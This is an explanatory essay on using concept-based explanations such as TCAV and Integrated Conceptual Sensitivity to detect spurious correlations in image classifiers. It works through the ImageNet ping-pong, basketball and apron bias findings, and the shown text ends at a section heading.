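# Detecting Spurious Dataset Correlations with Concept-Based Explanations

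## Spurious correlations and how concept scores detect them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "zebra" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on many labelled pictures. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to use any regularity that helps predict the label, including one that has nothing to do with the object. For example, people mostly photograph cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a classifier can label many of these pictures correctly from the colour of the ground. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses this example and notes that such a model tends to label a cow as a camel when the background is yellow.

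A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of what the label means. The feature becomes a shortcut if a trained model uses it to make predictions. Some researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading its questioners' faces and could not answer when it could not see them.

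Concept-based explanations are one way of looking for shortcuts. An auditor chooses a concept that people understand, such as "grass" or "stripes", gathers pictures of it, and measures how the model's prediction for some class responds to that concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The paper's first results included a link between the class "ping-pong ball" and a racial group. Such a result describes a trained model, and it is easily confused with the separate question of what it shows about the pictures in a dataset.

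### How a classifier comes to use a coincidence

For each picture, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. During training, the algorithm uses these scores and the correct label to calculate a penalty for the error, then adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. Training supplies only pictures and labels, with no information about what defines each class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with a collection of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land.

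The network often relies on the background even though it could learn to recognize the bird instead, and one reason is how the penalty works. A classifier that uses the background can label most of the training pictures correctly and confidently. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the penalty on those pictures then flattens out, which leaves little pressure to learn anything about the birds. The model overfits to the few remaining exceptions, such as landbirds over water, instead of learning a rule that covers them.

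How easily a network can extract a feature also affects how much the network relies on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which two features predicted the label. The core feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut feature was less reliable but amplified in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Purely linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. The researchers then repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A standard network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less accurately. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than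 the object does.

Developers normally check a classifier on a test set, which is a group of pictures kept out of training. The test set is often a random part of the same collection, so it contains the same coincidence. Suppose that 95 of every 100 waterbirds in the collection are over water, and 95 of every 100 landbirds are over land. A classifier that responded only to the background would score about 95% on the test set. It would get every landbird over water wrong, but there are too few of those to lower the score much.

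A spurious correlation may even improve a model's test results. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's test error and its dependence on the spurious feature, so using the feature can improve performance as long as new data resemble the old. Developers who select models by test accuracy alone may therefore favor those that rely on the spurious feature.

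*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for finding shortcuts, lists several cases from medical imaging. Some models relied on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs, although a drain is a treatment and is usually inserted after diagnosis. In another case, the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels with perfect accuracy.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

One of the cases that Bell and Wang discuss is a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image when they take an X-ray, and its position differs slightly from hospital to hospital. The model had learned to detect the token. Someone who says that these data "have a problem with tokens" could mean any of the following:

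1. The data contain an association. The token's position and the label "pneumonia" go together more often than chance would produce. Counting is enough to establish this dataset association, and no model needs to exist.
2. The model encodes the feature. Its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for each picture, contain enough information to work out where the token is.
3. The prediction relies on the feature. Moving the token, with the lungs left exactly as they are, changes the prediction.
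4. The association is spurious. The token's position is no part of what "pneumonia" means, which is a human judgement.

None of these claims implies the next. A feature can be associated with a label without the network encoding it, because the feature may never reach the network. The example code for Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, resizes each picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels long, then keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels. This crop would remove a mark at the very edge of a picture before the first layer, however well the mark predicted the label.

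A network does not necessarily rely on a feature associated with the label, because it may learn to use other features that predict the label. Kim and colleagues trained a network on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each containing a written caption that named the correct class. The network could have classified the cabs using the caption alone. Its accuracy on pictures without captions suggests that it used the image of the cab more than the caption.

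A network can encode information that its output does not rely on. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a small network that takes three whole numbers and has three internal units. One unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and the last holds the third number alone. The output copies the unit with the full sum and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. An investigator can always read the sum of the first two numbers exactly from its unit, but replacing the 5 with any other number leaves the output at 9.

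Larger models show the same gap between what they encode and what they use. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a model's activations, and take the probe's success as evidence that the model uses the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removed the property from the activations and measured the effect on the model's main task. It found that a probe's high accuracy did not mean that the model used the information for that task. In medicine, *SHORTKIT-ML* cites work in which patients' demographic attributes could be recovered from a model's representation of radiology images, despite having no direct clinical relevance. This shows that the model encodes the attributes, but finding out whether its diagnosis changes with the patient's sex or age requires a different test.

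A correlation is not spurious just because a classifier relies on it. A zebra classifier that depends on stripes is doing what its developers would want. Other cases are less clear. Kim and colleagues considered it common sense that red was important for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. But a dogsled can appear without dogs, so a developer who wanted to recognise the vehicle by itself might well call the huskies a shortcut.

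Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this by reversing its bird example. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those that arise through sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Either can become a shortcut. Collecting more pictures in a more representative way could remove the correlation with the signature, but not the one with water.

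Statisticians have a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang studied how machine-learning researchers use the term. They sampled 200 of the 713 papers returned by a search, kept the relevant ones, added some frequently cited works, and coded the resulting 65 papers by hand. Very few relied on causal theory. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or did social harm. A correlation can be spurious by one standard and acceptable by another. Tides and moonlight, for example, correlate because the moon drives both, so the relationship is spurious in the statistical sense, but the brightness of the night would still predict the tide fairly well. The definition at the start of this section depends on what the label means, so it belongs with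 the objection that a correlation is irrelevant to the task.

A model can rely on a feature that has no association with the label in the dataset being audited. Developers often take a network already trained on a large general dataset and train it further on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases from the first stage can persist even when the fine-tuning data do not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that models inherit such biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them. An auditor who finds that a model relies on a feature therefore still has to find out which dataset, if any, caused it.

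### From example pictures to a TCAV score

TCAV tests whether a trained model relies on a concept, without retraining the model. For example, it can test whether a classifier's "zebra" prediction depends on stripes.

The auditor first collects concept images, here pictures of any striped things, and a comparison set of random pictures. The Captum tutorial uses 120 of each. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from a search engine. The pictures do not have to come from the model's training data, and usually do not, so an auditor can test for concepts that the developers never labelled.

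Next, the auditor runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records that layer's activations. If the layer has *m* units, each picture becomes a list of *m* numbers, or a point in *m*-dimensional space. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary in this space. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

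In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) judge whether the network encodes a concept by how accurately the boundary separates pictures that were not used to fit it. They treat whether the network uses the concept as a separate question. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy layer by layer. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, whereas accuracy for objects and other more abstract concepts rose in the later layers.

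To get from encoding to use, the auditor turns to pictures of the class in question, in this case zebras. For each zebra picture the auditor computes the gradient of the "zebra" logit at the chosen layer. The gradient is another list of *m* numbers, and each one is the rate at which the logit would rise if the activation of one unit increased. Multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adding up the products gives the conceptual sensitivity:

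S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for picture x, h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the "zebra" logit, and v is the CAV. The same quantity has a more intuitive form. Move the activation a tiny distance ε along the CAV, see how much the logit changes, and divide by ε:

S(x) = [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε, as ε shrinks towards zero

A positive value means that a small shift towards "striped" makes the network more likely to predict "zebra". The shift is made inside the network rather than in the image, so the test of reliance is indirect. The test is also local. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that a high sensitivity does not show how much a concept contributed to the decision, because moving towards the concept might raise a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

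The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures whose conceptual sensitivity is positive. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every picture towards the class, and a score near 0 usually means it pushes them away. A score around 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

A pixel heat map shows which parts of a single image affect the prediction, but as Schrouff and colleagues note, one cannot simply average such maps to learn what matters for a whole class. A TCAV score covers the whole class and tests a concept that the auditor has named. This helps when a heat map highlights the correct region but the model may be using the wrong feature within it. *Mask of Truth* raises this possibility for glaucoma detection from eye photographs.

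### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chosen layer has only two units and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). This vector has length one, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The auditor has five zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Gradient times CAV | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
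| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| E | (3, −1) | 1.8 − 0.8 | 1.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Their mean is 0.74. A step of 0.01 along the CAV would raise the logit by about 0.02 for picture A and by about 0.002 for picture B. The score counts the two pictures equally, however, which can distort comparisons between concepts.

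The score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction, or that 80% of the zebra pictures contain stripes. The calculation does not count how often stripes and zebras occur together in a dataset.

Captum uses a variant of the gradient that averages over several points, and it reports the size of the effect alongside the share of positive values. Its tutorial runs the stripes test on 50 zebra pictures. At one layer the score was 1.00 with one set of random comparison pictures and 0.98 with another, so changing the set moved one zebra picture from positive to not positive.

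The choice of layer can matter much more than that. In many networks, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, plus a constant. The gradient at that layer is then the list of weights, which is the same for every picture. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. If the weights in the example were (2, 1), all five zebras would have a sensitivity of 2.0 and the score would be 1, which would look like agreement among five pictures but would rest on a single calculation.

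### Setting one concept against another

When the comparison set is random pictures, related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to produce CAVs that point in partly the same direction. An auditor may want to know which concept matters more, so Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs. The auditor trains the linear classifier to separate the two concepts from each other, and the resulting vector points towards one and away from the other. With more than two concepts, the auditor can compare one against a mixture of the others, such as striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones.

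Swapping the two concepts in a relative score reverses the vector, which in the example above would become (−0.6, −0.8). Every sensitivity then changes sign, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If no sensitivity is exactly zero, the two scores add up to 1, so the second adds no information. A high relative score for "women" against "men" could arise because the class logit rises with "women", falls with "men", or both. Even if neither concept has much to do with the class, one may still score higher than the other.

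### The significance test

A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of images, so even a random set yields a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time, which gives 500 TCAV scores for the same concept, class and layer. They then apply a t-test, which compares the average score's distance from 0.5 with the spread of the scores. The test is two-sided because a concept can make the model less likely to predict a class, as well as more likely. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. In their zebra experiment, this procedure removed a layer at which "dotted" had received a high score.

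Concept scores can vary considerably between runs. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note that practitioners may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Their analysis shows that the variance of the CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. The score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, because sensitivities close to zero can keep switching sign. Averaging the score over independent runs reduces its variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs. For a fixed supply of random pictures, they recommend several runs of modest size over a single large one.

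With 500 runs, though, the t-test will detect very small effects. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and would easily pass. Passing shows that the direction of the effect is consistent across retrainings, but gives little information about its size.

Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the test described in the paper differs from the one in its released code. The paper compares the scores with the fixed value of 0.5, while the code compares them with the scores of random CAVs, built from random pictures on both sides of the boundary. After consulting the original researchers, Schrouff and colleagues followed the code. The Captum tutorial also compares the concept with random ones.

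Whether a concept counts as significant can depend on whether its score is compared with 0.5 or with the scores of random CAVs. Suppose random CAVs average 0.6 for some class, and the concept under test also scores 0.6. The concept looks significant when compared with 0.5, even though it scores no higher than an arbitrary direction. Readers of a published TCAV result therefore need to know which comparison the auditor made, and software that follows the released code may not reproduce the test in the paper.

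A concept can get a significant score even if the model does not use it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation. The network reached 100% accuracy on test pictures without relying on colour, but its activations still encoded colour, and a linear classifier could find a direction from red to green. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but colour still passed the significance test in two of the network's three layers.

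## Ping-pong balls and race in ImageNet classifiers

The claim that image classifiers connect ping-pong balls with a racial group comes from one sentence in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017). Kim and colleagues then tested it with TCAV. The networks in both papers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. The version most developers use for training has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million pictures.

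ImageNet's creators found the photographs through image search engines, then paid online workers to check that each one contained the right object. The dataset has classes for "basketball" and "ping-pong ball" but none for race, and the workers were not asked to describe the people in the pictures. Any statement about race in these classes is therefore about perceived race, which someone judged later from how people look.

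### Typical and atypical basketball pictures

Stock and Cisse began with the basketball class because its pictures often include people. They wanted to see which pictures a trained network treated as typical of the class (prototypes) and which it treated as atypical (criticisms).

Stock and Cisse sorted the pictures with an adversarial attack, which repeatedly makes tiny changes to the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error penalty. The picture looks the same to a person, but after enough steps the network usually changes its prediction. In a separate test on 20 classes, at most ten steps cut the accuracy of the ResNet-101 network from 77% to 8%. The number of steps needed roughly indicates how far a picture lies from the boundary between classes, and Stock and Cisse used it to choose both groups.

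They also tested whether pictures chosen this way help people understand a class. Participants had to assign a new picture to one of six groups. Participants succeeded 57% of the time when the groups consisted of prototypes and criticisms, and 50% when the groups consisted of randomly chosen pictures. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 7-point difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The method may not summarise a class much better than a random selection.

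For basketball, Stock and Cisse compared the people in the two groups with those in the training pictures:

| Basketball pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because a picture can show both. Stock and Cisse concluded that the network had learned a biased representation of basketball, in which pictures of Black people were typical, even though the class was nearly balanced.

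The differences are large, but the samples were probably small. Stock and Cisse inspected a subset and don't say how many pictures it contained. Their experiments used ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 pictures per class. The percentages are consistent with as few as nine prototypes (seven showing a Black person and four showing a white person) and ten criticisms. In a group of nine, one picture changes the result by 11 percentage points.

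The photographs may also differ in ways other than the race of the people in them. Suppose most of the Black players appear in photographs of professional games, with a full court and a crowd, while more of the white players appear in school gyms or posed portraits. A network that responded to the court and the crowd would then produce much the same table.

To test more directly whether the classifier relies on skin colour, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the skin colour of the people. ResNet-101 classified every picture containing a Black person as "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. But two real photographs always differ in other ways too, such as pose, lighting and clothing. Stock and Cisse also do not report how many pairs they tried, so it is unclear how often the pattern would fail.

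They also include one heat map, for a picture that the network correctly labelled "basketball". The most important regions covered the player's jersey and skin. A map like this can't separate the effect of the jersey from that of the skin, since both are in the same small part of the picture.

### One sentence about ping-pong

After the basketball results, Stock and Cisse explain that they focused on racial biases because people can easily spot them. They then mention that pictures of "Asians dressed in red" were "very often" classified as ping-pong ball, but they give no counts and describe no comparison pictures. In the same paragraph, they note that the network often predicted "traffic light" for street lamps against a blue sky.

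The remark combines perceived race with the colour of clothing. At least three kinds of reliance would explain it, and they lead to different predictions for other pictures:

| Person in the picture | If the network relies on perceived race | If it relies on red clothing | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, in red | ping-pong ball | ping-pong ball | ping-pong ball |
| Asian, in another colour | ping-pong ball | another label | another label |
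| Not Asian, in red | another label | ping-pong ball | another label |
| Not Asian, in another colour | another label | another label | another label |

Stock and Cisse report only on the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. Testing them would require pictures for the other rows. The two features could easily appear together in photographs of the sport, because China's national team often plays in red.

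Colour alone can strongly affect these networks. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) swapped the colour channels of ImageNet pictures, which changes the colours but not the shapes. The network VGG16 had correctly labelled 42 school buses, but after the swap it recognised only about 8% of them on average. In 80 classes, it lost at least three quarters of its correct answers. Red clothing could therefore plausibly affect the ping-pong prediction even if skin colour or facial features did not.

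Some of the pictures may also have shown table tennis. Someone who searches the internet for Asian people in red sportswear will find table-tennis players, perhaps with a bat or a table in view, and "ping-pong ball" would then be a reasonable label. In their main experiment, Stock and Cisse found that many official errors were reasonable labels. They showed people the pictures that ResNet-101 had officially misclassified and asked whether the network's label was relevant. When they counted a label as correct if at least four of five people accepted it, the error rate fell from 22.7% to 9.5%. Without the ping-pong pictures or a description of them, readers cannot tell how many of the "ping-pong ball" predictions were mistakes.

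### Four racial concepts

Kim and colleagues tested the ping-pong class in two Google networks, GoogleNet and Inception V3, with four racial concepts, which their appendix labels latino, eastasian, african and caucasian. They say the result quantitatively confirms Stock and Cisse's finding, and note that the signal for race grew stronger towards the network's output.

The scores were relative, which helps when testing race. Because all four image sets show people, each CAV should mostly exclude the general difference between pictures with and without a person. But as with any relative score, a high score for the East Asian concept could arise because the ping-pong logit falls with the other three concepts.

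TCAV scores can become more extreme towards the output without the concept having a larger effect on the prediction, so the stronger signal there is hard to interpret. One reason is that CAVs for abstract concepts tend to be more reliable in later layers. Another is that in GoogleNet, only an averaging step and a weighted sum lie between the last block of layers and the logits. Each CAV therefore gets a standard TCAV score of either 0 or 1 at that block, as it does at the layer just before the logits, and intermediate scores come only from averaging over several CAVs.

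The original remark by Stock and Cisse was about how often the network labelled pictures of people "ping-pong ball", whereas TCAV starts with pictures from the ping-pong class. A network could therefore pass one test and fail the other. For example, a small shift towards the East Asian concept might raise the logit for every ping-pong picture, even if hardly any picture of an Asian person without a ball received the label.

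Whether TCAV separates race from red clothing depends on the concept pictures. Kim and colleagues took many of theirs from a larger release of ImageNet, which has categories beyond the 1,000 classes. If the East Asian pictures included more red clothing or sport than the other three sets, the CAV would partly reflect that difference. An auditor could reduce the problem by matching the sets for clothing and setting, and could also test "red clothing" as a separate concept.

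### Gender, aprons and bikinis

Kim and colleagues also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The wearer's gender isn't part of the definition of an apron, so this would be a spurious correlation if women appear more often in the apron pictures than in the others. The score is a reason to check how often women appear, but it doesn't measure this.

An early version of the same paper used a slightly different score, which adds the whole CAV to each activation and counts how often the probability of the class goes up. The concepts "women" and "model women" were both important for "bikini", which led Kim and colleagues to realise that most pictures in the class showed professional models, typically very slim, who did not represent how people wear bikinis in general. The concept "baby" was important for "school bus", and some of the school-bus pictures included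 young children. "Red" was important for "cucumber", which they attributed to tomatoes and other red vegetables in the same photographs.

In the bikini and school-bus cases, the researchers supported their explanation by describing what was in the class's pictures. An automated count in *Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) also supports their explanation for bikinis, since a face-analysis model labelled 86% of the faces in that class as female. Kim and colleagues report no similar check for ping-pong balls.

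It is also unclear how large a bias a gender score indicates. Tong and Kagal (2020) studied this in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* by training networks whose bias they controlled. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an older network already trained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses. In one version, all the doctors in the training pictures were men and all the nurses were women. Other versions used a more balanced mixture or reversed the pattern. Tong and Kagal then measured the accuracy gap between subgroups and ran TCAV with 100 concept pictures for each gender.

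| Men among doctors, and women among nurses, in training | Accuracy gap, in percentage points | "Men" score for doctor | "Women" score for doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 100% | 54% |
| 75% | 3.7 | 96% | 57% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 89% | 82% |
| 25% | 9.2 | 58% | 91% |
| 0% | 25.9 | 62% | 94% |

The concept scores moved in the expected direction and were closest together in the balanced model, but they were a poor measure of the size of the problem. Between the first two rows, the accuracy gap shrank from 19.4 points to 3.7, while the difference between the scores only fell from 46 points to 39, so an auditor who saw just the scores would think the two models were almost equally biased.

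The scores for "nurse" are even harder to explain. In the model trained on male doctors and female nurses, "men" scored 98% for nurse and "women" scored 56%, and both scores were nearly the same as for doctor. If the model had simply learned to connect men with doctors and women with nurses, the two classes should have shown opposite patterns.

Tong and Kagal also concluded that their gender concepts unintentionally measured race. Most of the people in their concept pictures were white, and in a second experiment, on basketball and volleyball players, this raised the scores for volleyball but not for basketball. Portraits of faces also worked badly as concept pictures when the photographs to be classified showed whole bodies. Both problems could affect the apron and ping-pong results, because the "female" and "East Asian" concepts also depend on whatever else the chosen photographs have in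 common.

### From a prediction to a correlation

Kim and colleagues say Stock and Cisse found that ping-pong balls are highly correlated with a particular race. This changes the claim, because Stock and Cisse described what a network predicted for certain pictures of people, whereas a correlation between the ball and a race would be an association in the dataset. Neither paper counts the people in the ping-pong class by perceived race.

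The results must still reflect something in the training pictures, because a network trained only on ImageNet has no other source from which to learn about ping-pong. But the cause could be red shirts, indoor sports halls or a few unusual photographs. The network's response to a kind of picture it rarely saw in training may also be a side effect of what it learned from other pictures. The results therefore do not show that most ping-pong pictures contain Asian people, or even that Asian people are more common in them than in other classes.

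ImageNet's image searches are one possible source of an association between ping-pong balls and race. According to Dulhanty and Wong, ImageNet's creators translated their English search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. A Chinese search for "ping-pong ball" would plausibly return many photographs of Chinese players. But the creators translated the terms for other classes too, so translation alone would not make the ping-pong class different. The association would also require people to appear more often in the Chinese results for ping-pong balls than in those for other classes, such as teapots.

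Later counts of people in ImageNet do not report skin colour for the ping-pong ball class. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reports it only for ImageNet's categories of people. Dulhanty and Wong covered all 1,000 object classes, but counted people by apparent age and gender.

### How a balanced class can carry an association

For basketball, Stock and Cisse did count the training pictures, and found almost equal shares of Black and white people. They said the reasons for the network's bias were unclear, but suggested that Black people might be more common in the basketball class than in the other classes. They left the question to future studies.

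The idea works because a classifier has to tell classes apart. It does not help the network to know that 53% of basketball pictures show a Black person unless it also has some idea of how common this is elsewhere. The relevant comparison is a ratio:

association ratio = share of basketball pictures with the feature ÷ share of other pictures with the feature

A ratio of 1 means that the feature gives no information about whether a picture belongs to the class. Stock and Cisse supply the upper number of this ratio but not the lower one. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the pictures in all other classes show a Black person and 30% show a white person:

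| Feature | Basketball pictures (measured) | Other pictures (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black person | 53% | 5% | 10.6 |
| At least one white person | 55% | 30% | 1.8 |

The basketball class shows Black and white people about equally often, yet a Black person in a picture is much stronger evidence for "basketball" than a white person is. With 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, 50,480 pictures would show a Black person, and 530 of those, or about 1 in 95, would be basketball pictures. For white people, the figures would be 550 out of 300,250, or about 1 in 546. A picture chosen at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a basketball picture.

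One in 95 is still a small chance, so the feature alone would be of little use to the network. It matters more when the rest of the picture is ambiguous. If everything else made "basketball" and "not basketball" equally likely, and the features gave independent evidence, a ratio of 10.6 would raise the probability of basketball from 50% to about 91%, and a ratio of 1.8 would raise it to about 65%.

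But the average over all other classes can be misleading, because a network is unlikely to confuse most of them, such as dogs, birds and kitchen equipment, with basketball. When it has to choose between basketball and volleyball, it matters how often Black and white people appear in volleyball pictures. If Black people appeared in 10% of those pictures and white people in 60% (again, invented numbers), the ratios would be 5.3 and 0.9. A white person would then be slight evidence against basketball, even though white people appear in more than half of the basketball pictures.

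If 90% of the pictures in every class showed a white person, each class would be heavily skewed, but the ratio would be 1, so a classifier could not use the feature to tell the classes apart. The data would still represent people badly, but that is a different problem from a spurious correlation.

For ping-pong balls, both numbers are missing. Even if only 20% of the pictures in the class showed an East Asian person, the claim could still be true, because if the share in other classes was 2%, the ratio would be 10.

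### Players in the picture, and newer classifiers

There is separate evidence that the people in ping-pong pictures affect the prediction. Wagner and colleagues developed a heat-map method that searches for the smallest set of pixels whose removal changes the network's answer. Such searches can add faint patterns that mislead the network, so the method prevents any unit from responding more strongly than it did to the original picture. In a test on 1,000 images, a search without this protection could always produce evidence for an object that was not there, but this never happened on GoogleNet with the protection.

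When Wagner and colleagues applied the method to GoogleNet's "ping-pong ball" and "hockey puck" predictions, removing the ball or puck was not enough to change the prediction. The search also had to delete pixels belonging to the players and their equipment. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which balls and pucks often appear with players.

This fits the TCAV result, since it shows that GoogleNet was using the players in the example pictures. But it does not show which aspect of the players mattered. It could have been a raised arm, a shirt or a face, and the researchers did not compare players of different races.

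All of these ImageNet results come from networks introduced in 2014 (GoogleNet) or 2015 (ResNet-101 and Inception V3). No one appears to have published a repeat of the ping-pong race test on a newer classifier, so it is unknown whether current models behave the same way.

Better networks may still rely on the surroundings of sports equipment. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested newer ImageNet classifiers on pictures that contain a spurious feature but not the object itself. ConvNeXt-L, a strong model also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, labelled 100% of the puck-free pictures in the hockey set as "puck". It gave a real puck picture a higher "puck" probability than a puck-free one only about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result concerns the setting rather than race, and the 100% is not an error rate for ordinary photographs because the pictures were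 selected for this test.

The closest recent test of race uses video. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) used computer graphics to make short clips of a person performing an action. They made seven versions of each clip, changing only the skin and keeping the movement, clothing, camera position and background the same. This avoids the main weakness of Stock and Cisse's paired photographs. In one case, a model labelled the same movement "cartwheeling" when the figure had lighter skin and "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had darker skin.

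All three models in the main test sometimes changed their prediction when only the skin tone changed. The most accurate, TC-CLIP, did so most often. Several pairs of skin tones seemed to cause more changes than others, but almost none of these differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The models may be sensitive to appearance in general without treating any particular skin tone differently, or the clips may not have been realistic enough to reveal a consistent pattern. A comparison with a neutral change, such as a different shirt colour, would help show whether skin tone has a special effect, but this test varied only skin tone.

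A researcher could test the ping-pong claim the same way, by rendering one person in a red shirt and in a blue one, with different facial features and skin tones, to fill in all four rows of the earlier table. For basketball, Schrouff and colleagues tried to control for clothing and background more simply, by using photographs of basketball players for both sides of their race concept.

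## Basketball and race: two concept scores that disagree

Schrouff and colleagues repeated the basketball audit on EfficientNet-B3, a 2019 network that labels 81.6% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. They built four concepts from the game (ball, hoop, floor and jersey) and two relative concepts about people. For perceived gender, they contrasted pictures of men with pictures of women, and for perceived race, darker-skinned players with lighter-skinned ones. They scored 100 basketball pictures with TCAV and with their own measure, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS).

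| Concept | How well a linear classifier separates it | TCAV score | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | about 99% | 1 | highest |
| Hoop | about 99% | 1 | second |
| Floor, jersey | about 99% | 1 | lower |
| Perceived gender | 94% | 0.85 | same as chance |
| Perceived race | 75% | 0.91 | same as chance |

Guessing would give 50% in the second column. Perceived race matters almost as much as the ball according to the TCAV scores, but no more than a CAV trained on shuffled labels according to ICS. The paper does not specify which end of the race concept is positive, but its phrase "darker vs lighter skin" suggests that the 0.91 refers to darker skin.

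The researchers also tested the network on a few hand-picked pictures with what they call strong minority attributes, and it correctly labelled them "basketball". They warn that this is "not a proof that this model is not biased".

### How ICS works

A TCAV score depends only on whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the prediction. ICS estimates how much of the prediction the concept accounts for, so it has to compare the picture with a baseline, an activation a′ that stands for missing information. The basketball audit used the activation of a plain white image.

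ICS(x) = [(f(x) − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(f(x) − a′)) · v dt

As before, f(x) is the picture's activation and v is the CAV, but h is now the predicted probability of the class instead of its logit. The term in square brackets is how much further the picture lies along the CAV than the baseline does. ICS multiplies this distance by the integral, which is the average conceptual sensitivity (the slope of h along the CAV) on the straight line from the baseline to the picture.

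Averaging over the line matters because the slope at the picture itself can mislead. A probability close to 1 can hardly rise further, so the slope there is almost zero, even if the concept is the main reason the probability is so high.

The formula becomes simpler if the baseline is the picture's own activation with some of the concept subtracted, a′ = f(x) − λv, where λ sets how much. ICS is then h(f(x)) − h(a′), the drop in probability after the subtraction. Suppose that subtracting "ball" lowers the probability of basketball from 0.97 to 0.40, giving an ICS of 0.57, while subtracting "jersey" lowers it only to 0.96, giving an ICS of 0.01. A sign count would usually record the picture as positive for both concepts.

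Like TCAV, ICS changes the activation, not the photograph. Schrouff and colleagues could flip a concept in the activations without changing the prediction, using an input that looked identical to the original. A low ICS for race is therefore no substitute for changing a player's skin colour in the picture and running the classifier again.

### The coloured bars

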